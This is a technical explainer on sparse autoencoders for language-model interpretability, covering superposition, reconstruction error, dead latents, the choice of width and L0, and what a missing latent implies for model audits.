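# How many features sparse dictionaries find in model activations, and what their residual error means for audits

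## What a sparse dictionary is and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or a security hole in a piece of code. People could then read the list to learn what the model is working with, which is very hard to do from the raw numbers.

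Auditors also care about what is missing from the dictionary. If a search finds no entry for deception, the model may still have a concept of it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many entries the dictionary has, how closely sums of those entries match the model's activations, and what is in the part they fail to match, since in practice there is always some mismatch.

### Activations, features and superposition

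A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons than that add their output to it. A single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that processes each token on its own) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP layers so far contain about a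 hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely have a single clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which the model encodes each unit of information, called a feature, as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A direction can involve many neurons, so one neuron can contribute to many features.

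A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A model can use these too if it tolerates some crosstalk, in which one active feature looks like a faint activation of several others. This arrangement, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

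Rarity matters because crosstalk does damage only when features coincide. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature pushes the number up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1. A rule that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present. If each is independently present on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in ten thousand. A purely linear reading of the same number recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A poor score from a linear reading therefore does not prove that a feature is missing.

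Nobody knows how many features a real language model stores this way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a reason to expect a great many, because the model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. But models can also drop features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that, in the toy setting of Elhage and colleagues, a layer above a critical width gives every feature an appreciable direction, but below that width only some features get one. So a model may really lack some concepts, and a claim that a concept is absent can be true.

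A *concept* is a property that a person names, such as "this text is in French", and the model may or may not represent it. A *feature* is a unit of information that the model does represent. It is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. A *latent* is one entry in a learned dictionary. Many papers also call latents features, which assumes that the dictionary's entries match the units the model represents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use "latent" to avoid this assumption in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's release of open dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models.

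### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number per latent. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In the standard version of 2023, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline, the two steps are:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

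x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of z is the strength with which that latent is active, so x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

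loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second penalizes latent activity, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without that penalty, a network with many more latents than dimensions could copy x exactly using meaningless directions.

The charge has a side effect. It falls on how strongly latents are active as well as on how many are, so it drags every activation towards zero and the reconstruction comes out too small. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, removed it. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and sets all the others to zero:

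z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The number of latents in the dictionary is its *width*. The average number active on one token is its *L0*, which in a TopK autoencoder is simply k. The researcher chooses both, but in the ReLU version can set L0 only indirectly, by tuning λ. The dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues use a later variant, JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and the penalty depends directly on the number of active latents. Their widths range from about 16,000 to about a million, with target L0s between 10 and 150.

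Transcoders and crosscoders are related to SAEs and often appear in the same literature. A transcoder, as in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for activations from several layers, or several models, at once.

### A worked example

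Suppose a model has three-dimensional activations and represents five features: Right (1, 0, 0), Left (−1, 0, 0), Forward (0, 1, 0), Up (0, 0, 1) and Down (0, 0, −1). Up is the model's feature for "this text is in French".

Someone trains a TopK dictionary on this model with k = 1 and ends up with four latents:

| Latent | Direction | Score on x = (3, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 |
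| 3 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |

On one token, Right has strength 3, Forward has strength 4 and French has strength 1, so the activation is x = (3, 4, 1). To keep the sums easy, we set the offsets to zero and use the same directions for the encoder as for the decoder. To get each latent's score, we then multiply each coordinate of x by the matching coordinate of the latent's direction and add the results. For latent 3, the score is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

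TopK keeps latent 3 and discards the rest. The reconstruction x̂ is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0). The *residual error*, which is different from the residual stream, is x − x̂ = (0, 0, 1). The error's squared length is 1 and the squared length of x is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26, so the dictionary misses 1/26 of the activation's squared length, a little under 4%.

That 4% is the entire French feature. The dictionary has more latents than the space has dimensions, but it still misses this feature because none of its four latents points upwards.

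A ReLU autoencoder with the same directions and zero offsets would do far worse. Latents 1, 2 and 3 would all be active, at 3, 4 and 5, and the reconstruction would be (6, 8, 0). The error, (−3, −4, 1), has a squared length of 26, the same as if the dictionary had returned all zeros. The error is this large because latents 1 and 2 together reconstruct the same part of the input as latent 3, so that part is counted twice. The encoder has to prevent this double counting, which is why training lets its weights diverge from the decoder's even where the two start out the same.

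### Measuring the residual error

Over a whole dataset, the standard measure of what a dictionary leaves out is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With x̄ for the average activation:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always outputting the mean, x̄. The FVU can exceed 1 if the dictionary is bad enough (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, 2026). Papers often report "variance explained" instead, which is 1 − FVU, so an FVU of 0.2 is the same result as 80% of variance explained.

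FVU measures only the size of the error. In the imaginary model, a better dictionary could reproduce the first two coordinates perfectly and still ignore the third. If the activations have a mean of zero and an average squared length of 25, and the third coordinate is used only for French, which appears on one token in a thousand with strength 1, the FVU is about 0.001 ÷ 25, or 0.004%. An auditor would see a dictionary that explains 99.996% of the variance but contains nothing about French.

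Real models can produce scores almost this good for a different reason. Many of them have a few very large values in a few dimensions, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, so the FVU is very low even if the SAE reconstructs everything else poorly. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models tested, so most of the error is not an artefact that a better training method removes. The distortion is milder in some released dictionaries, such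 as Gemma Scope 2, where the FVU outside the dominant direction is roughly twice the total FVU. Anyone who relies on a reported FVU should ask for the figure with that direction removed.

FVU also doesn't measure how much the missing part affects what the model does next, as McDougall and colleagues note about their own scores. A small error might matter more than a large one.

### Features, latents, live latents and matches

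During training, some latents stop being active on any input, and they then get almost no signal to change. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of Anthropic's, and called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The widest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones, roughly 12 million. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token, so up to 35% of the variance could remain in the residual error.

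The share of latents that are dead depends largely on how the dictionary is trained. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. They then initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the residual error. With both changes, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the sample size, since a latent for something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens will usually count as dead on a sample of ten million.

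People tend to conflate four numbers when they discuss dictionaries, and all four differ in the imaginary model. The model represents *five* features, and its TopK dictionary has *four* latents. Only *three* of those latents are live. Latent 4 is never selected because the model has no feature pointing backwards, so whenever latent 4 scores above zero, latent 1 scores higher. Only *two* of the live latents match a feature, since latent 3 is a blend of Right and Forward.

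An auditor of a real model knows the dictionary's width, because someone chose it, and can count the live latents by running enough text through the dictionary. The number of features is unknown, and so is the number of latents that match one. Checking a match requires knowing the features beforehand, which is possible only with data that researchers have built themselves. Shi and colleagues say that widths such as 16 million or 34 million describe the fitted dictionary, not the number of features. They add that the team behind the first Gemma Scope release similarly warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. Latents may overlap, or a wider dictionary may have replaced one latent with a few narrower ones.

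### When no latent turns up

Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for a concept and finds no latent for it. What follows?

In the imaginary model, a search for French finds nothing even though the model represents French, because the feature is in the residual error. A search for Backward also finds nothing, because the model has no such feature. An auditor looking only at the dictionary can't tell these two results apart. A search for Right can also fail if the auditor tests it on the wrong token. Latent 1 matches Right exactly, but it was inactive on (3, 4, 1), where Right was present at strength 3, because latent 3 was active instead.

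Failing to find a latent for a feature is therefore some evidence that the model lacks the feature. The evidence is stronger if this particular dictionary was likely to contain the latent had the model had the feature. McDougall and colleagues take it as known that SAEs miss some features completely and that wider SAEs capture some of those. At the end of 2025, they still listed how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, as open problems.

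## Choosing the width and the number of active latents

A dictionary's width and L0, both chosen for training, strongly affect how likely it is to contain a latent for a given feature. No formula gives the right values in advance, because they depend on the features the dictionary is supposed to find. Researchers therefore pick a layer and a body of text, set a compute budget, and train dictionaries at several widths and L0s. They choose a width after checking how many latents are dead and comparing the results on several measures.

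### The layer and the text

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and using it should help with features that the model spreads across the outputs of several layers. They also expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. Gao and colleagues chose a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features but not yet much specialization in predicting the next token.

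A width that is enough at one layer may not be enough at the next. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and ran the model with its activations replaced by the reconstructions. At the same widths and L0s, the model kept most of its performance with reconstructions from the first two layers, lost much more with those from the next three, and gradually did better again with those from deeper layers.

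The training text matters because a dictionary can only learn latents for things that occur in it. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's training data, then fine-tuned them on chats for the instruction-following versions of the model. He, Wang and colleagues also studied instruction-following models, but trained their dictionaries on educational web pages. For a concept that comes up mainly in conversation, a failed search is more informative in a dictionary trained on chats. But the dictionaries trained on web pages still contained latents that could steer the model towards refusing requests.

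Some activations never reach the dictionary. Three large open releases leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release by Alibaba's Qwen Team, filters out extremely large activations, which occur mostly on the first token, but does not specify the threshold. Excluding these activations makes training more stable, but a search of the dictionary then covers only the remaining activations.

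### Two rules for spending compute

With everything else fixed, training compute is proportional to the dictionary's width times the number of training steps. The same amount of compute can train a wide dictionary for fewer steps or a narrower one for more. Gao and colleagues describe two rules for choosing between them.

One rule for training a dictionary, written L(C), is to use the combination of width and training length that gives the lowest error for the compute available, even if more training would lower the error further. Researchers have long used this rule for language models. Another rule, L(N), is to choose a width and train until the error stops falling. This takes more compute, but it shows how good a reconstruction the training method can achieve at that width.

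Gao and colleagues call the first rule "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. A language model's loss measures the quality of the predictions people want from it, but people train a dictionary for its latents and use the reconstruction only as a means of getting them. Errors at different widths are also "not a fair comparison", because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily. Picking one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, and picking one out of 1,048,576 takes 20, so each active latent in the wider dictionary can carry six more bits about the activation. The error can therefore fall even if the individual latents are no closer to the model's features.

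The number of tokens needed to train to convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the width. A dictionary 16 times as wide therefore needs five to six times as many tokens and 84 to 97 times as much compute. Even so, each latent learns from fewer tokens, because it gets a training signal only when it is active. At a fixed k, the average latent is active on k/n of the tokens, so at 16 times the width it learns from only about a third as many. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break down, since the number of useful tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero. They recommend training on a number of tokens between those given by the two rules. They trained their widest dictionary, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

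Anthropic used the first rule, and its *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the method on a four-layer transformer. The researchers trained dictionaries of many widths for different lengths of time, and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Trends from small runs can guide the choices for a large one. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the best width and number of training steps both followed power laws in compute, with the width growing somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used this analysis to decide how long to train their dictionary of 34 million latents.

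These laws do not determine the best width precisely. In some cases, when Anthropic halved the width and doubled the training time, keeping compute constant, the squared error changed by less than 1% but L0 fell by 30%. The laws also cannot be used to choose the sparsity penalty λ, because losses with different values of λ are not comparable. Anthropic chose λ by looking at which latents were most useful for interpreting the model.

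### Why a wrong L0 spoils the latents

In the same 2024 experiments, Anthropic trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of the four-layer model. Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised the normalized error from 10% to 25%. Researchers usually treat such results as a trade-off, in which a low L0 gives a shorter description of each token but a larger error, and they consider any reasonably low L0 acceptable.

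Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0, the average number of features active on a token, and that a dictionary with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents. The imaginary model from the previous section shows why. Three features were active on the token (3, 4, 1), but the dictionary could use only one latent. A perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the five features, would keep only Forward, for a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10. The dictionary that blended Right and Forward into one latent had a squared error of 1. If such tokens are common, training to minimize the error will produce the blend.

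Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five features, an average of two of which were active at a time. The fifth feature tended to appear with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started a second dictionary at the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each came to include part of the fifth. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents included a negative part of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly include a small negative part of a Harry Potter feature.

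The damage was worse on a larger set of 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while one with exactly the right latents had an error of 4.88, so comparing the two by error at equal L0 would select the wrong dictionary. An L0 of 18 also produced blends but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Extra width does not fix an L0 that is too low, because it adds latents without allowing more of them to be active at once.

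Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, but blending raises the average similarity between pairs of latents, because two latents point in more similar directions when both contain part of the same feature. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, in which researchers train a small classifier (a probe) to detect a named concept from just a few latents, gave its best results at about the same L0.

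The figure of 200 is rough. For one of the layers tested, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0s, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust their measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to be active too often while others still looked blended, so perhaps no single value suits every latent. Their main experiments on artificial data also used features at right angles, without the superposition that makes real models hard to interpret.

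Other tests suggest a lower range, or no single best value. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* runs eight tests on dictionaries, call an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise. Lower values often made latents easier to understand, but higher ones improved reconstruction and some measures of how well the latents separate concepts. In Qwen3-1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally preserved more of the model's performance. For an auditor who wants to know whether a concept is present at all, blended latents are a bigger problem than a long list of active ones, which favors the upper end of the range.

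It also seems safer to start training with an L0 above the intended final value and then lower it. On the artificial data, a dictionary that started with too high an L0 still found the correct features when the researchers lowered it during training, whereas one that started too low never fully recovered. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, had already lowered k gradually over the first tenth of training, but they did so because some latents otherwise stayed inactive until halfway through.

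### Dead and duplicate latents

A dictionary's nominal width is only useful if its latents are live. Anthropic's widest dictionary had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were live, fewer than the about 15 million live latents in OpenAI's widest dictionary, which had 16 million in total.

OpenAI uses two remedies for dead latents. It copies the decoder into the encoder at the start of training, so from the first step each latent scores highest on activations that point in its own direction and is active where it can improve the reconstruction. It also adds a loss term that revives latents that die later by moving them towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct.

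Anthropic already used the first remedy, and in April 2024 it reported that fewer than 1% of latents died. A month later, most of the latents in its dictionary of 34 million were dead, so a low death rate in small runs doesn't guarantee a low rate in a large one. *Llama Scope* also copied the decoder without adding the extra loss term and rarely had a problem with dead latents, but its widest dictionaries had only 128,000 latents. *Qwen-Scope* uses the extra term at similar widths, and almost all of its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents.

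Live latents can also be wasted if several are near-copies of each other. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts dead and duplicate latents in dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small open model. At the smallest width and an L0 of about 32, ReLU dictionaries had on average one dead latent but 247 duplicates (8% of the dictionary). TopK dictionaries had no dead latents and 15 duplicates. Anyone checking how much of the width is in use should therefore count duplicates as well.

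### What improves with width and what gets worse

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were generally better on all their measures, including how well the best single latent detected each of 61 known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues later added tests on which most wide dictionaries did worse. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0s from 20 to 1,000, on two small open models.

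The model's loss when it ran on the reconstructions generally improved with width for every type. So did scores on automated interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which passages will activate that latent.

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words starting with S may be inactive on a handful of those words. Absorption increased clearly with width in every type of dictionary except Matryoshka, where it increased only slightly. Wider dictionaries of most types also did worse on a test in which researchers delete a few latents to remove an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier meant to recognize professions. So a wider dictionary may have more readable latents and a lower error, yet be less reliable when an auditor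 uses one latent to check for a general concept.

All widths got the same amount of training text, but Gao and colleagues' growth rates imply that the widest dictionaries needed five to six times as many tokens as the narrowest to be equally close to convergence. Insufficient training could therefore explain some of the decline, but it probably isn't the main cause. In dictionaries of 16,000 latents, Karvonen and colleagues found that many measures had reached most of their final level after 50 million tokens, a tenth of the total. Absorption also has a direct cause in the training objective, because L0 falls when a specific latent also stands in for a general one.

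Karvonen and colleagues do not combine their measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. Someone choosing a width therefore has to decide which failures matter most for the task. In an audit, a general latent's failure to activate on some inputs it should cover can matter more than a slightly higher reconstruction error.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

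Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, avoid committing to a single width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, the first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 8,192 the next, and all 32,768 the largest. If x̂₁, x̂₂ and x̂₃ are the reconstructions from these three sets of latents, the main part of the loss is:

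loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for punctuation but none for commas. The punctuation latent has to fire on commas, or x̂₁ will be wrong there. A comma latent further down the list can add detail to x̂₂ and x̂₃, but it can't replace the punctuation latent on commas without making the first term worse. An ordinary dictionary has only the last of the three terms, so nothing stops the punctuation latent from no longer firing on commas once a comma latent covers them.

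Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly worse, but they did best on five of the eight measures that Karvonen and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, mostly at L0s between 40 and 200. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data, shows the same pattern of better latents despite poor reconstruction. These results are further evidence against choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error.

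Other results for Matryoshka dictionaries are less favourable. Their advantage in removing unwanted concepts did not appear in Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models in *SAEBench*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that their latents can still be redundant, blended or hard to interpret. They also seem to depend more on the random starting point of training. On one measure of agreement between runs that differ only in that starting point, where 1 is perfect, *Beyond SAEs* gives Matryoshka dictionaries 0.71 and TopK dictionaries 0.84. Researchers must still choose the largest width, as well as all the smaller ones. The open Gemma release *a bunch of matryoshka saes* uses narrower inner dictionaries than Bussmann and colleagues did, to make the most frequent features easier to study.

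### Choosing by the shortest description

Error alone can't decide between widths, because an unlimited dictionary with one latent for every possible activation would have no error and explain nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of error. Suppose we want to send someone the list of active latents for a token. For each one, we need to say which latent it is and how strongly it is active. With D for the width and B for the number of bits used for each strength, the description length is at most about:

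description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For an open dictionary for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would ever be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits and its strength another 7, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) The ordinary dictionary needs fewer bits than either alternative, but the comparison favors it unfairly because its reconstruction isn't exact.

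Under the formula, each active latent takes 21 bits to describe in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 27 bits in one of 1,048,576, so the wider dictionary gives a shorter description only if it can reach the same error with an L0 at least 22% lower. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. Wider dictionaries with a lower L0 had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrower ones with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments.

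This method has seen little use on language models, partly because it can only compare dictionaries with nearly the same error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it therefore can't be used to choose L0 at a given width, since changing L0 changes the error. It is also a questionable guide for an auditor looking for something rare. Under this formula, doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent on every token, while a latent for a rare concept helps on very few tokens. A more efficient code, which Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe, uses fewer bits for common latents and reduces this bias. Even then, the dictionary that gives the shortest description of typical text may not contain the concept the auditor is looking for.

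### Widths in current releases

Most auditors of open models will use a dictionary that someone else has trained. The main recent releases offer these sizes:

| Release | Models | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1M | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 32k, 64k, 80k, 128k | 50 or 100 |
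| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | 16k, 65k | 80 or 160 |

The L0s are all below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for two small models. The widths are far below the 16 million and 34 million latents of the 2024 dictionaries, but those each covered one layer of a large commercial model, whereas *Qwen-Scope*, for example, covers every layer of seven models.

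The stated reasons for these widths have little to do with how many features a model might have. *Qwen-Scope* sets the standard width at 16 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the Qwen Team added dictionaries at 64 times the number of dimensions "to capture more fine-grained representation structure". The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters, but its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the same number as the smallest model in the release, so the standard rule gives both a width of 32,000. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models within the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed k.

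On the page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one set of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, Google generally recommends widths of 64k or 256k and suggests browsing the latents at each width. All the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were trained with the Matryoshka method, which Google DeepMind (2025) says "helps SAEs detect more useful concepts". The full range of widths is available for the residual stream at four layers of each model, while the other layers have only 16k and 256k.

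A wider dictionary doesn't always preserve the model's behavior better. He, Wang and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. At the same L0, those with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000. The researchers suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause, but did not test this.

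An auditor who has ready-made dictionaries of several widths can search more than one. It makes sense to search both wide and narrow ones, because a specific concept may have a latent only at a width of a million, while a general one may have a more complete latent at 16,000. Training a new dictionary for an audit takes more compute with each added latent. The best use of that compute is probably a Matryoshka dictionary as wide as the auditor can train close to convergence with few dead latents, with L0 as low as it can go before the latents start to overlap more.

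## Whether a levelling-off of the error gives the number of features

When dictionaries of different widths are trained on the same activations, the FVU usually falls steeply at first as width increases, then flattens. If it seems to stop falling at a width of N, the reason may be that every feature already has a latent, so further latents have nothing left to reconstruct. In that case, the model would have about N features. Knowing this would be very useful in an audit, because a dictionary with a latent for each of the N features and none for deception would be strong evidence that the model has no feature for deception.

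The imaginary model from the first section has five features, but its error does not level off at five latents with either k = 1 or k = 3. With k = 1, as in the previous section, a latent that blends Right and Forward reconstructs tokens like (3, 4, 1) much better than a latent for either feature alone. Adding such blends to a dictionary that already has one latent per feature therefore keeps lowering the error well past five latents. With k = 3, a good enough encoder would need only four latents to bring the error to zero, because any vector in three dimensions can be built from at most three of the four directions that point from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners.

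### The error curve for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of dictionaries for GPT-4 with different widths and different values of k, each trained to convergence. With n for the width and ln for the natural logarithm, it is:

FVU = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first exponential shrinks towards zero as the dictionary gets wider. The second does not contain n at all. It is the *error floor*, the level that the curve approaches however wide the dictionary becomes. For a fixed k, the formula reduces to a power of the width plus a constant:

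k = 32: FVU = 1.493 × n^−0.1626 + 0.199

k = 256: FVU = 2.565 × n^−0.2499 + 0.167

These give the following errors:

| Width | FVU at k = 32 | FVU at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited (the floor) | 0.20 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 has the same features whichever k a researcher picks, but changing k lowers the error floor from 0.20 to 0.17. So the floor depends on the researcher's choices as well as the model.

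The width at which the curve flattens, which could be used to estimate N, varies even more than the height of the floor. Suppose an auditor calls the curve flat once doubling the width lowers the FVU by less than 0.01. Under the formula, this happens at about 25 million latents for k = 32 and about 3 million for k = 256. With a threshold of 0.005, it happens at about 1.8 billion and 45 million. The largest of these four estimates, all for one layer of one model, is more than 600 times the smallest.

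The floor is also far from anything anyone has measured. At k = 32 and a width of a million latents, 44% of the error is still above the floor, and halving that part takes about 71 times the width. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so they could not include it in a consistent series. The formula's values for 16 million and a billion latents are therefore predictions.

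A different fit to the same layer of GPT-4 gives a very different floor. For the lowest error achievable with a given amount of training compute, Gao and colleagues report this curve, where C is the compute as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

The floor of 0.09 should match the other formula's floor, since unlimited compute allows both unlimited width and training to convergence. But 0.09 is only about half of 0.17 or 0.20. A different k cannot explain the gap, because the first formula reaches a floor of 0.09 only when k is about 360,000, and that formula holds only for k far below the number of dimensions. At least one of these floors is wrong. Neither is close to the data, since halving the part of the error above 0.09 would take almost 4,000 times the compute.

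### A fit for Gemma, and a curve without a floor

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to an open model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used the dictionaries that Google had released for layer 20, with seven widths from about 16,000 to about a million and L0s near 60. With W for the width:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^−0.317

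This gives an FVU of 0.31 at the smallest width and 0.22 at the largest, where the floor already makes up 85% of the error. Halving the part above the floor takes about nine times the width, so a dictionary with more than nine million latents would still have an FVU of 0.20.

This floor is close to the one for GPT-4 at k = 32, but the resemblance probably means little, because both floors probably depend on the passages used. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages and found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues used 1,024-token passages and ignored the first 200 tokens of each.

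The Gemma floor is an extrapolation too, and the same errors fit a curve that has no floor:

FVU = 12.8 × W^−0.555 + 0.372 × W^−0.04

The no-floor curve stays within 0.001 of the fitted curve at all seven widths. It passes below 0.186 at about 37 million latents and reaches 0.16 at a billion, where the fitted curve gives 0.19. Most of the remaining error comes from something that dictionaries learn extremely slowly if the no-floor curve is right, or from something they never learn if the fitted curve is right. An auditor would want to know which is true, but we can't tell from these seven dictionaries.

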